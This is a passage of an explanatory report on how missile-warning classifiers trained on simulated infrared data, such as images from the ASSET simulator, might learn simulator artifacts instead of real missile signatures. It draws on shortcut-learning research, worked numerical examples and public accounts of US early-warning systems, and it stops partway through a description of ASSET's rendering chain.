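# Missile detection models that learn simulator artifacts instead of real missile signatures

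## Missile warning and why its detectors are trained on simulated data

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, working out where the missile is heading, and alerting people who can act before it arrives. The main space-based method is overhead persistent infrared (OPIR), in which satellites continuously watch the Earth for the heat of rocket exhaust. Software sorts the satellite data before any person sees it. Some of that software may now consist of models that learned from example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Real examples are scarce, so developers make many of the training images with a simulator.

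A missile detector trained on simulated data can score well by recognising simulator artifacts and ignoring the missile's signature. A signature is the physical pattern a missile produces in a sensor, such as the brightness of its exhaust plume over time. Simulator artifacts are regularities that come from the way the simulator produces the data, and in real data they are absent or have nothing to do with missiles. No public study has shown a fielded missile-warning system relying on such artifacts. The reasons to take the risk seriously come from theory, inspection of simulators, experiments with infrared and radar recognition, and the record of warning systems in service.

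### From exhaust plume to warning centre

A rocket motor's exhaust plume contains very hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly in a few infrared bands, notably near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those bands, so a satellite sensor tuned to them receives little light from the ground, and the plume gets easier to see as the missile climbs out of the thick air. The plume's brightness changes with altitude and drops when a stage burns out.

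The United States has watched for plumes this way since 1970, when it launched the first Defense Support Program (DSP) satellite into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the last two of the 23 DSP satellites went into a graveyard orbit in September 2026. Newer infrared satellites now do the same job. From geosynchronous orbit, a single pixel can cover a kilometre or more of ground, so a missile is usually a point-source target, meaning it is too distant to show any shape and appears as light spread over a few pixels. A detector must therefore rely on brightness, changes in brightness, and motion.

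Everything else in the scene, such as cloud, terrain and sun glint, is clutter, and some of it is hot. The DSP sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Albon counts these detections as a useful by-product, but missile-warning software has to reject them. The difficulty of detecting a target depends largely on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of its signal divided by the typical size of random fluctuations. A low brightness threshold catches faint plumes but also lets noise through, and there is so much data that even rare errors add up. Suppose a sensor has a million pixels and reads them once a second, and noise alone pushes a pixel over the threshold one time in a million. That averages one false detection a second, or 86,400 a day. The software therefore has to link detections across successive images and keep those that persist and move as a climbing rocket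 would.

This linking happens mostly on the ground. *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), a sponsored post in Breaking Defense, described the job as turning raw sensor data into "actionable tracks". A track is the estimated path of one object over time.

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how people in the United States then assess the result. A satellite detection triggers an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. Analysts there try to confirm that the detection is legitimate, look for corroboration from ground-based radar, and check the calculated trajectory and target. They quickly inform military and political leaders if they believe the threat, but not if they judge it an error. Radar detects reflected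 radio waves instead of emitted heat, so a glint that looks like a plume in infrared should not produce a matching radar detection. Specialists call the use of two physical effects to check a detection dual phenomenology.

The radar check protects better against false alarms than against missed launches. Radar can contradict an infrared alert, but if the infrared software misses a real launch, there is no alert until the missile rises into a radar's view. Hruby and Miller estimate that an intercontinental missile attack leaves only about 15 minutes for a decision. Hypersonic weapons lengthen the delay because they glide and manoeuvre at lower altitudes, so ground radars detect them later in flight. Hruby and Miller thought a warning system for such weapons might come to rely on space-based sensors alone, using two types of them in place of the infrared and radar pair.

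### What a trained classifier is

Older warning software follows rules that people wrote. A rule might require a point of light to exceed a set brightness in five successive images and move within a certain range of speeds. Vladislav Chernavskikh, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024), described rule-based systems as predictable and transparent because their behaviour follows directly from the rules their developers wrote. However, these systems need constant updating when conditions change.

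A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, here "launch" or "no launch". In machine learning, developers write the program, but a training procedure determines the rule that separates the categories. It does this by finding values for the program's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that give the right answers on examples.

Developers might start with 10,000 short infrared clips, half of which contain a launch, each correctly labelled 1 for a launch or 0 for no launch. They use 7,000 as training data. For each of these clips, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure measures how far the score is from the label and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Another 1,500 clips are validation data, which the developers use to compare versions of the classifier, decide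 when to stop training, and choose the score above which the system declares a launch. The training procedure never adjusts parameters on these clips. The last 1,500 clips are test data, which the developers don't use until the end. If the finished classifier labels 1,470 of them correctly, its test accuracy is 98 per cent.

The test set works well for detecting a classifier that has only memorised its training clips. The 98 per cent figure estimates accuracy on further clips from the same source. If all 10,000 clips came from one simulator, it estimates accuracy on that simulator's output. Applying it to a satellite requires a separate argument that simulated and satellite data are alike in whatever respects the classifier uses.

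Accuracy also combines two errors, missed launches and false alarms, that have very different consequences in missile warning. The detection rate is the share of real launches that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Half of the clips in the example contain a launch, but almost all the scenes a satellite records are harmless, so a false-alarm rate that looks small in the laboratory can produce more false alarms in use than analysts can handle.

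### Recorded launches and unrecorded attacks

No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so no sensor has recorded such an attack. Experiments can't supply the data either, because a country can test a few missiles but cannot rehearse an enemy's massed strike with the enemy's own weapons, timing and countermeasures.

Hruby and Miller state that data exist for the signatures of ballistic missile launches. Countries test ballistic missiles, space rockets produce similar plumes, and conventional missiles have flown in several wars. According to Albon, DSP satellites detected launches in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. For newer or less tested missiles, Hruby and Miller say developers may have to add simulated data based on physical models of rocket combustion. In 2021 they found little data for hypersonic weapons, and thought synthetic data would need design information and accurate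 flight models. They added that synthetic data are no substitute for large amounts of real data, even where developers can produce them.

Some real data exists for training missile detectors, but it is limited and uneven. It includes many flights of some missiles and few or none of others. Most of the flights were recorded one or a few at a time, by whichever sensors were in orbit.

Developers also simulate data for reasons unrelated to rarity. A simulator produces exact labels because it places the missile in the scene, whereas someone has to work out afterwards which pixels of a real recording held the missile and how bright it truly was. A sensor still under construction has produced no recordings, yet its ground software has to be ready when it reaches orbit. Much of the real data is also classified, so developers without clearance cannot use it.

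### ASSET

The best-documented American simulator for this work is the AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool (ASSET), developed by the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), a graduate school. Its principal backer is now Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that buys its satellites and ground systems. In *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation*, the command traces ASSET to a model that supported student research in 2015.

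ASSET is a physics-based image-chain model. It calculates the light that a scene gives off and follows that light through each stage of a camera until it becomes an image file. *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors* (Fernandez, 2019), a master's thesis at the institute, supplied the stage that models the two common types of detector chip. This stage converts the electrons that light frees in the detector to a voltage, then to the whole numbers a computer stores. The current version of ASSET covers the whole Earth, changes in scene and sensor over time, several sensors viewing the same events, and a range of targets and backgrounds.

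*AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool* explains that the Air Force Institute of Technology built ASSET because some applications need large volumes of data with precisely known ground truth, which real sensors cannot practically provide. The paper also says that ASSET reproduces "sensor artifacts", which are flaws such as noise and blur that real cameras also have. Including them makes the simulated images more faithful. This report uses "simulator artifacts" to mean features of simulated images that real images lack, or that have no connection with missiles in real images.

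Young, Steward and Gross (2017) treated realism as a requirement from the start, writing in *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing* that analysis of synthetic data is meaningful only if the data are "truly representative of real sensor collections." They compared ASSET's output with laboratory cameras and with satellite data, including images from Landsat-8, an American Earth-observation satellite. Landsat images can be used to check whether a simulator renders land, water and cloud accurately. But they contain few if any missile plumes, and because they are single snapshots, they cannot be used to check how a scene changes from second to second.

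Space Systems Command says ASSET supports Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), the Space Force's new ground-processing system for missile-warning satellites. It also supports the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor and a planned layer of tracking satellites in medium Earth orbit, as well as ground systems for wide-field-of-view sensors and assessments of the Next-Generation OPIR satellites. Developers of the wide-field-of-view ground systems used ASSET images before one such sensor went into orbit in 2022. US government agencies and their contractors can obtain the tool.

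Training AI is one of ASSET's stated uses. The command mentions large volumes of data to support machine learning, and the ASSET team mentions teaching artificial intelligence "to understand data". Bryan Steward, one of the tool's creators and chief scientist at the command's OPIR laboratory, said that even developers with access to classified data report using ASSET for up to 90 percent of their work. That figure is a maximum from someone with a stake in the tool, and it covers all development work, of which training classifiers may be a small part. Still, it suggests that developers in the field routinely use simulated data, even when they could use other data.

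Steward also said that ASSET's images look exactly like what a camera would capture. They may look that way to a person, but a classifier processes every pixel value across thousands of images and can pick up statistical differences too slight for anyone to see.

Suppose a quirk in the simulator's code leaves a faint numerical trace in every image that contains a missile and in no others. A classifier trained on these images can score well by detecting the trace. It also passes validation and testing, because those images come from the same simulator and carry the same trace. Even a fresh batch with new missiles over new terrain doesn't expose the problem, because the same program generates it. Real images taken from orbit lack the trace, so the detector may miss a real launch or raise an alarm over something harmless that resembles the trace. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of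 rule a shortcut. It works on the training data and on tests drawn from the same source, but fails elsewhere because it uses the wrong cue.

### Machine learning in service

Public sources only partly show how far learned classifiers have entered operational missile warning. In 2024, SIPRI described early-warning systems as relying on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories and pass them to human operators, and cautioned that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can learn about any further integration. After a workshop of 30 specialists in February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists similarly reported in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to fuse data for tactical early warning and is "likely exploring" machine learning. Participants ranked early warning among the lower-stakes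 uses of AI, but they were thinking of rule-based systems. They considered AI riskiest where stakes are high and data on real events are scarce.

In October 2025, SciTec (2025), the contractor that writes FORGE's data-processing software, announced that the Space Force had accepted a new version into operation on 23 September. Matt McHugh, a SciTec executive, said the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack", which was making the system more sensitive so that it could detect stealthier threats sooner. Space Operations Command confirmed that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had added the new mission data processing to its operations.

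That sentence, from a company's press release, is the clearest public sign of machine learning inside a working American missile-warning system. "AI/ML" could mean a neural network that decides whether a bright point is a missile, or equally a routine that cleans up images before conventional rules take over. The risk from simulator artifacts would differ a good deal between the two. SciTec gave no error rates and did not describe any training data. Space Systems Command praised the improved sensor processing in its account of the same delivery but did not mention AI.

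Space Systems Command lists FORGE among the programmes that ASSET supports, and SciTec says FORGE uses machine learning. Neither has said that FORGE's learned components were trained on ASSET images or any other simulated images.

In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) reported in September that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, had requested proposals for software that fuses video, satellite imagery, radar and other feeds. The software should issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Those alerts could go to an analyst or drive automated workflows. Confidence scores would be of little help against a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on the wrong cue can be highly confident whenever that cue is present.

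### The argument over decision time

In a public debate on 24 January 2025, speakers debated the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that includes missile warning. One side argued for speed and the other for caution. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the debate as *PONI Live Debate* (2025).

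Sarah Mineiro, founder of Tanagra Enterprises, argued for automating parts of missile warning. A country targeted by an intercontinental missile has roughly 25 to 30 minutes to respond, with little flexibility, and the time people spend interpreting sensor data leaves less time to decide on a response. Mineiro wanted machines to process the data, characterise objects and calculate flight paths, because they do this faster and so give the human decision-maker longer to think. She ruled out giving machines the authority to release weapons. She also said that AI was already in use across nearly the whole network, including in missile-warning analytics, but she did not distinguish learned systems from rule-based ones.

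Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, opposed the motion. He asked what training data anyone would use for nuclear war and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one." He contrasted this with self-driving cars, which developers can test on the roads where the cars will later drive. AI systems, he argued, are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and effectively blind outside their training data. A system might therefore seem reliable in peacetime, win its operators' trust, and then fail in the crisis it was built for. Keeping a person in charge would not necessarily help. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. Scharre also thought the gain in decision time could vanish if leaders did not know whether to believe the algorithm.

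Scharre's January 2025 judgment about novelty described the AI systems of that time. It is now dated as a statement about AI in general, because the most capable models have advanced so much since. It is more accurate for a classifier with a narrow task and fixed parameters, which can draw only on its training examples.

The two speakers disagreed less about detection than the motion suggests. Scharre accepted computer vision for finding mobile missile launchers, and said machines do well where data are plentiful and everyone agrees what a better result is. He objected to using them to predict a surprise attack, where neither condition holds. Mineiro conceded that training data are limited and thought AI more appropriate for identifying and characterising threats than for deciding on a counter-strike. Spotting a plume meets Scharre's second condition, since a missile either has launched or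 has not. It meets the first only partly, because real launches are on record but the launches that would matter most are the least like those recordings.

Simulation is the obvious answer to Scharre's question about the training set, though neither speaker discussed it as a source of training data. A developer can simulate as many attacks as computing time allows. But they will all depend on the programmers' assumptions about how missiles burn, how sensors respond and how an enemy would time its launches, and a test set from the same program will share those assumptions.

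## Theory: why a classifier prefers a simulator artifact

Whether a classifier learns to rely on a flaw in its simulated training data depends on how much information the flaw adds to what the signature already provides, and on which cues the classifier learns first.

### Core and spurious cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) attributes to shortcut learning many neural network failures that researchers had treated separately. In one case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to get reasonable results.

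Geirhos and colleagues described a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They distinguished it from an overfitted rule, which fails even on new examples from the same source, and from the intended rule, which works on both kinds of data.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put this in terms of probability. Split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and let y be the label. The split has to meet two conditions:

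- In training, p(y | c, s) ≠ p(y | c).
- In deployment, p(y | c, s) = p(y | c).

Here p(y | c) is the probability of the label given only the core part. Also knowing s improves the prediction in training but adds nothing in deployment. Shortcut learning means the classifier relies on s. For a missile detector, c would be the brightness and motion of the point of light, and s might be a faint numerical trace that the simulator leaves around every target it inserts.

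By this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on which two data sources are being compared. For example, if every simulated launch starts from a known missile base, location is a useful cue for detecting launches by a country that uses only those bases, but misleading for one with mobile launchers.

### Two cues and one score

Suppose a detector receives two numbers for each clip, x measuring the signature and y measuring a simulator artifact. In clips without a target, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In clips with a simulated target, the mean of x is 2 and the mean of y is 3, with the same standard deviation. Within each group, x and y are independent, and half the clips contain a target.

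The best linear rule weights each cue by how far a target shifts its average, which gives the score 2x + 3y. Background clips average 0 on this score and targets average 2×2 + 3×3 = 13, so the best threshold is halfway between them, at 6.5. The score's standard deviation is the square root of 2² + 3², about 3.61. This puts the threshold 1.80 standard deviations from either average, so the rule detects 96.4 per cent of simulated targets and gives false alarms on 3.6 per cent of background clips.

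A rule that uses only the signature has its threshold at x = 1, one standard deviation from either average. It detects 84.1 per cent of targets with 15.9 per cent false alarms. Any developer comparing the two rules on simulated clips would choose the one that includes the artifact.

If no real clip carries the artifact, real targets average 4 on the combined score, well below the threshold. If every real clip carries it, clutter averages 9, well above it.

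| Data | Both cues: detection | Both cues: false alarms | Signature only: detection | Signature only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.4% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Real, artifact in no clips | 24.4% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Real, artifact in all clips | 96.4% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Real, artifact in clutter only | 24.4% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

When only real clutter carries the artifact, the strict definition no longer applies, because the artifact is informative again but now indicates clutter instead of a missile. The combined rule then does worse than a coin toss.

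When the artifact is missing, the signature-only rule detects 84.1 per cent of real targets and the combined rule detects 24.4 per cent, but these rates are not quite comparable because the signature-only rule also raises over four times as many false alarms. Its false-alarm rate of 15.9 per cent would be too high for a missile-warning centre. If its threshold is raised until false alarms fall to 3.6 per cent, the same as the combined rule's, it still detects 57.8 per cent of real targets, more than twice the combined rule's rate. Lowering the combined rule's threshold until its false alarms reach 15.9 per cent raises its detection rate to only 54.3 per cent, because the useless cue y still adds random variation to the score.

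Tanaka and colleagues found the same reversal in trained models on a problem unrelated to missiles. Their models predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change which one does better, but it does change many of the models' input measurements. A model using all the measurements scored 0.85 on the original test problems, where 1 is perfect prediction, and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to measurements that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 on both.

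### What a held-out simulated test measures

On a test set of 1,500 new simulated clips, the combined rule would label about 1,446 (96.4 per cent) correctly and the signature-only rule about 1,262. The combined rule is better on simulated clips, and its accuracy on them is the same whichever of the three real cases in the table applies.

The score also does not indicate which cue produced it. A detector with no artifact to use would reach the same 96.4 per cent detection and 3.6 per cent false alarms if the signature averaged 3.61 instead of 2. It would keep those figures in service if the simulated signature were accurate, whereas the detector that relies on the artifact would not.

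Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this ambiguity in a small experiment, training a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, so testing on new pictures made the same way could not show which the network was using. When the researchers moved the objects, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had used position.

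In the two-cue example, the artifact wins because the best possible rule in simulation includes it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, in which many rules score about equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Suppose both cues averaged 8 for simulated targets. A rule using either cue alone would then be right on 99.997 per cent of simulated clips, and a test on 1,500 clips would usually find no errors in either rule. In service, without the artifact, the signature rule would be as accurate as before, but the artifact rule would miss nearly every target.

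The formal definition also has a weakness in this case. If the missile signature nearly determines the label by itself, the artifact adds almost no information, so it hardly counts as spurious under the definition, even though training can still produce a classifier that relies on it.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained each system while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set its starting parameters. Scores on data from the same source as the training data barely changed, but scores on tests designed to probe particular behaviours varied from copy to copy. In a structural failure, however, every copy acquires the same flaw, so a developer who retrains a missile detector ten times and finds that the copies agree has learned little about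 whether they all depend on the artifact.

*Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, concludes that validation on same-source data is not a reliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere. It adds that when many rules fit equally well, a good score on data from another source can also be an accident.

### Why simple cues come first

When several rules fit the training data, the training procedure tends to favour the simple ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that would reduce the error fastest. The network therefore tends to learn cues that reduce the error quickly earlier than other cues.

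*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common explanation of why several kinds of network learn simple solutions first. A solution is simpler if it needs fewer units. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a unit is a kernel, a small filter that slides across the picture. When the parameters start out small, a large network at first behaves as if it had one unit. Its error levels off for a while, then drops as the network begins to behave as if it had two, and so on. On this account, the network should learn a simulator artifact that one kernel can detect before a missile signature that takes several. The same networks can also learn smoothly, without these stages, from different starting parameters.

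Zhang and colleagues derived the learning speeds for linear networks. Each pattern linking inputs to outputs grows exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of its correlation. If two correlations have a ratio of 3 to 2 and both weights start at 0.001, the weaker pattern's weight has reached only 0.1 when the stronger pattern's weight reaches 1. This separation requires a network with several outputs. A linear network with a single launch score has only one such pattern, so the weights on the two cues in the worked example would grow together in proportion to the cues' strengths.

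How often the artifact accompanies the label also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the spurious cue first when that cue's strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core cue. Here α is the share of training examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the label. If the spurious cue has a strength of 3 and the core cue a strength of 2, the network learns the spurious cue first when it agrees with the label in more than about 83 per cent of examples. A flaw in the code that marks every target and no background agrees with the label in every example. In experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), stronger spurious correlations also made shortcuts easier to learn.

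Learning the artifact first is harmful mainly because the network may then fail to learn the signature properly. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry matches the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The paper analyses how a two-layer network learns from such data under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a version of gradient descent that uses small random batches of examples.

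The weight on the third entry grows exponentially almost from the start. Soon the network classifies the matching examples with confidence, so they produce little error. Because error drives the parameter updates, the weights for the real signal then hardly grow. If λ is small enough, the network ends up right on nearly all the matching examples and wrong on nearly all the others, even with enough data to learn the signal if the third entry were absent. In simulations with a larger λ, the network eventually learned the signal, though some of its neurons kept using the spurious cue.

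A simulator that leaves an artifact on every target and on no background corresponds to a λ of zero. The comparison probably overstates the danger to a missile detector, because a plume's brightness is informative by itself, while the network can detect the signal in this puzzle only by combining two entries.

Experiments on larger image networks have found a similar loss. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of ordinary photographs. In one version of the training set, the digit matched the photograph's class in at least 15 of every 16 images, and in the other it was random. They trained some layers of a network on one version and the rest on the other to measure what each layer contributed to errors on images with random digits. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the digit, while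 deeper layers contributed mostly by losing features that would have identified the object. If a missile detector failed this way, filtering the simulator artifact out of its input would not restore the signature features it had lost.

A cue can be simple for a network to learn even if a person can't easily see it. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built artificial images in which one class contained only a particular band of spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradations of light to pixel-scale detail. The networks learned that class first whichever band it contained, even the finest, because the band distinguished the class well. A regularity in the last digit of pixel values could therefore be an easy cue.

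The bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. In an experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a network trained with SGD relied heavily on a simple spurious cue, while one trained with Adam, a widely used alternative, made more use of the core features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser, using images of handwritten digits with one added pixel that gave away the answer. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue and SGD's bias favoured it, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A developer would have to know how strong the artifact was to choose between them on this basis, and could then simply remove it.

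### Three causes of a simulation-to-measurement gap

A simulation-to-measurement gap is the loss of accuracy when a model trained on simulated data is applied to real sensor data. Such gaps are common, and even a large one does not prove that the model relies on simulator artifacts, because it can have other causes. The simulator's missiles, weather or sensors may cover only part of the real range. The simulator may also have the signature physics wrong, so that the detector relies on the missile signature but has learned an inaccurate version of it.

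All three faults can produce the same detection rate, but they need different remedies. In the worked example, detection fell to 24.4 per cent because real targets lacked the artifact. A rule that used only the signature would also detect 24.4 per cent if real plumes averaged 0.31 on the signature measure, x, instead of the simulated average of 2. It would detect the same share if the simulator modelled the physics correctly for one real launch in eight and the other seven came from missile types that left x no higher than the background. The first fault requires finding and removing the artifact, the second requires a better plume model, and the third requires more kinds of missile.

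*SynthPID*, a 2026 paper on reading engineering diagrams of pipes and valves, illustrates the problem of missing variation. It generated all its synthetic training diagrams from 12 originals. Accuracy at finding connections rose by 12.5 percentage points as the training set grew from 100 images to 400, and by another 5.1 points as it grew from 400 to 665. The paper attributes the slowdown to the small number of originals. A missile simulator with 12 plume models could run into the same limit however many clips it produced.

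Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed a way to measure part of this distinction. Their diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two data sources, and corresponds roughly to missing variation. Their correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels, which is closer to artifact reliance. Write p for probabilities in simulation, q for probabilities in real data, and z for a feature. Then:

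- Diversity shift is half the total of |p(z) − q(z)| over values of z found in only one source.
- Correlation shift is half the total of √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ|p(y | z) − q(y | z)| over values found in both, where Σ adds up the labels.

Diversity shift and correlation shift do not correspond exactly to the causes of a gap, because the same shortcut can produce different values of each. For example, a detector might rely on a trace that appears in every simulated target clip and no simulated background clip, with targets and backgrounds equally common in both the simulated and real data. If half of all real clips carry the trace regardless of label, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.5. If the trace occurs only in simulation, diversity shift is 0.25 and correlation shift is 0.35.

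Incorrect signature physics does not fit the scheme. Ye and colleagues assume that the features that determine the label occur in both sources and relate to the label in the same way. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) likewise describes diversity shift as new inputs from an unchanged data-generating process. A plume model that dims the exhaust at the wrong altitude breaks that assumption because the training data then come from a different process than the real data.

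An experiment with ordinary objects shows how far a gap can open without one familiar kind of shortcut. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, trained an image network on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object, each placed on a randomly chosen background. It scored 98.2 per cent on new synthetic images and 96.4 per cent on synthetic images with the background removed, but only 25.0 per cent on real photographs, where guessing would give about 10. The network was plainly not depending on the background. (Researchers in radar recognition have run the reverse test, removing the target.)

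Tang and Jia concluded that their models had not learned shortcuts based on context, but their test did not rule out shortcuts based on the objects. The objects were also computer-generated, and their surfaces or lighting could have carried regularities that remained when the background was removed. Randomly cropping and recolouring the training images raised accuracy on real photographs to 42.8 per cent. The improvement could reflect missing variation in the original training images, artifacts on the objects, or both.

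### More data and larger models

A simulator can produce any number of clips, so an obvious response is to train on many more of them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) analyzes when this should help. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Describing a candidate rule takes L bits, and correcting its predictions takes D extra bits per example. With N examples the total is L + N × D, and the learner settles on the rule with the lowest total.

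Suppose an artifact rule takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.10 bits per example, and a signature rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.01 per example. The artifact rule needs fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, after which the signature rule does. With only these two rules, more data removes the shortcut. Now add a third rule that combines the signature with an elaborate set of artifacts and takes 10,000 bits to describe and none per example. Beyond 900,000 examples this rule needs the fewest bits, so the additional data leads the classifier to rely on artifacts again.

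Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. Each image also had a colour, which was a simple cue to the answer, and a faint pattern in the last column of pixels, which was a complicated one. They trained networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from one cue to another. These sizes were close to those the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976. In the runs with the pixel pattern, the networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and less at larger ones. Real networks switched gradually, and the theory covers only cues that a model uses one at a time, so the theory cannot be used to predict how many clips a missile detector would need.

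A more troubling case is an artifact that comes from a fixed step in the simulator's code, because it may be both easy to describe and perfectly reliable in simulation. A rule that takes 100 bits to describe and no extra bits per example has the shortest total description at every dataset size, so more data from the same simulator will not displace it. In the two-cue example, too, more data would only make the estimates of the weights 2 and 3 more precise.

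Measurements on real images fit this expectation, though none isolates artifacts as the cause. Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled their synthetic training set, up to 12.8 million images. Accuracy on synthetic tests became nearly perfect, while the gains on real photographs almost disappeared. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) reports that gains for detectors of industrial parts shrank as the synthetic training set approached 4,000 images. *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026), a study of liquid threads breaking into droplets, added synthetic images to 250 real ones. The detection score on real images rose from 0.770 to 0.858 with 250 synthetic images, then slipped to 0.849 with 1,000. The researchers suspected that the detector was adapting to the look of synthetic images, but with only 37 test images, a drop of 0.009 could easily be chance. The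 large initial gain is a firmer result.

Larger models have not removed the problem either. Tang and Jia found diminishing gains as they enlarged one type of network from 18 million to 207 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found that neither larger networks nor common ways of varying the training images fully prevented shortcuts based on spatial frequency. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers the widest range of sizes, comparing language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that received the same fine-tuning examples. All three learned accidental correlations in those examples. The smallest did so most consistently, but size made no great difference.

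The better argument for large models is their prior training. Marty and colleagues point out that a model already trained on varied data needs less additional information to describe the robust rule, so it may learn that rule from fewer new examples. For missile detection, this would favour starting from a network trained on real satellite imagery over training a bigger one from scratch on simulated clips. Prior training would not help if the artifact still took less information to describe than the robust rule.

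Data from outside the simulator, or clips altered so that the artifact no longer tracks the label, can help a classifier learn the real missile signature in a way that more clips from the same simulator cannot. LaBonte and Muthukumar give a rough estimate of how much such counterexamples matter. In an idealised version of their model with a single neuron, the real signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that contradict the spurious cue. The rate is about 0.014 if one example in a thousand contradicts the cue and about 0.40, nearly 29 times faster, if one in ten does.

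## Inspection of simulators: the regularities they leave in the data

A flaw in a simulator can become a shortcut only if it helps a classifier tell clips with a missile from clips without one. If every pixel in every clip is slightly too smooth, the smoothness doesn't help the classifier in simulation, though the classifier may still do badly on rougher real data. But if only the pixels around the missile are too smooth, the classifier can use the smoothness to predict the label. Inspecting a simulator for artifacts therefore means checking whether each stage handles targets differently from everything else.

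Because recorded launches are scarce, a developer may be tempted to train a model on real empty scenes and simulated launches. Every regularity of the simulator, even one that affects all simulated pixels alike, then appears only in launch clips, so the model could use it to identify launches.

ASSET's published documentation is detailed enough for an outsider to trace how the simulator produces a frame. *Improving Detection of Dim Targets* (Young, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the whole process, and Fernandez (2019) describes the detector and its electronics in more detail. Both cover early versions of ASSET, and the current version may no longer make some of the simplifications described below.

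### From plume to labelled frame

The chain starts with the target's brightness. An ASSET user can supply a brightness curve over time, for instance from a separate plume model. Otherwise ASSET calculates the brightness from the target's size, temperature and surface, as if it were a warm solid body, or scales it to a chosen SNR. A solid body radiates smoothly across wavelengths, whereas exhaust gas radiates mostly in certain bands, so treating a plume as a solid body would give the wrong ratio in a sensor that compares two wavelength ranges. If a developer generates every target at an SNR of 3, 5 or 10, the classifier can learn to recognize those three brightness levels, even though the brightness of real plumes varies continuously.

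ASSET draws a target as a point if it is smaller than one sample of the background image (30 metres for Landsat), and as a sphere otherwise. Young argued that a target's shape hardly matters when a pixel covers 100 to 1,000 metres of ground. That is reasonable for a rocket body, but less so for its plume, which can grow kilometres wide in thin air.

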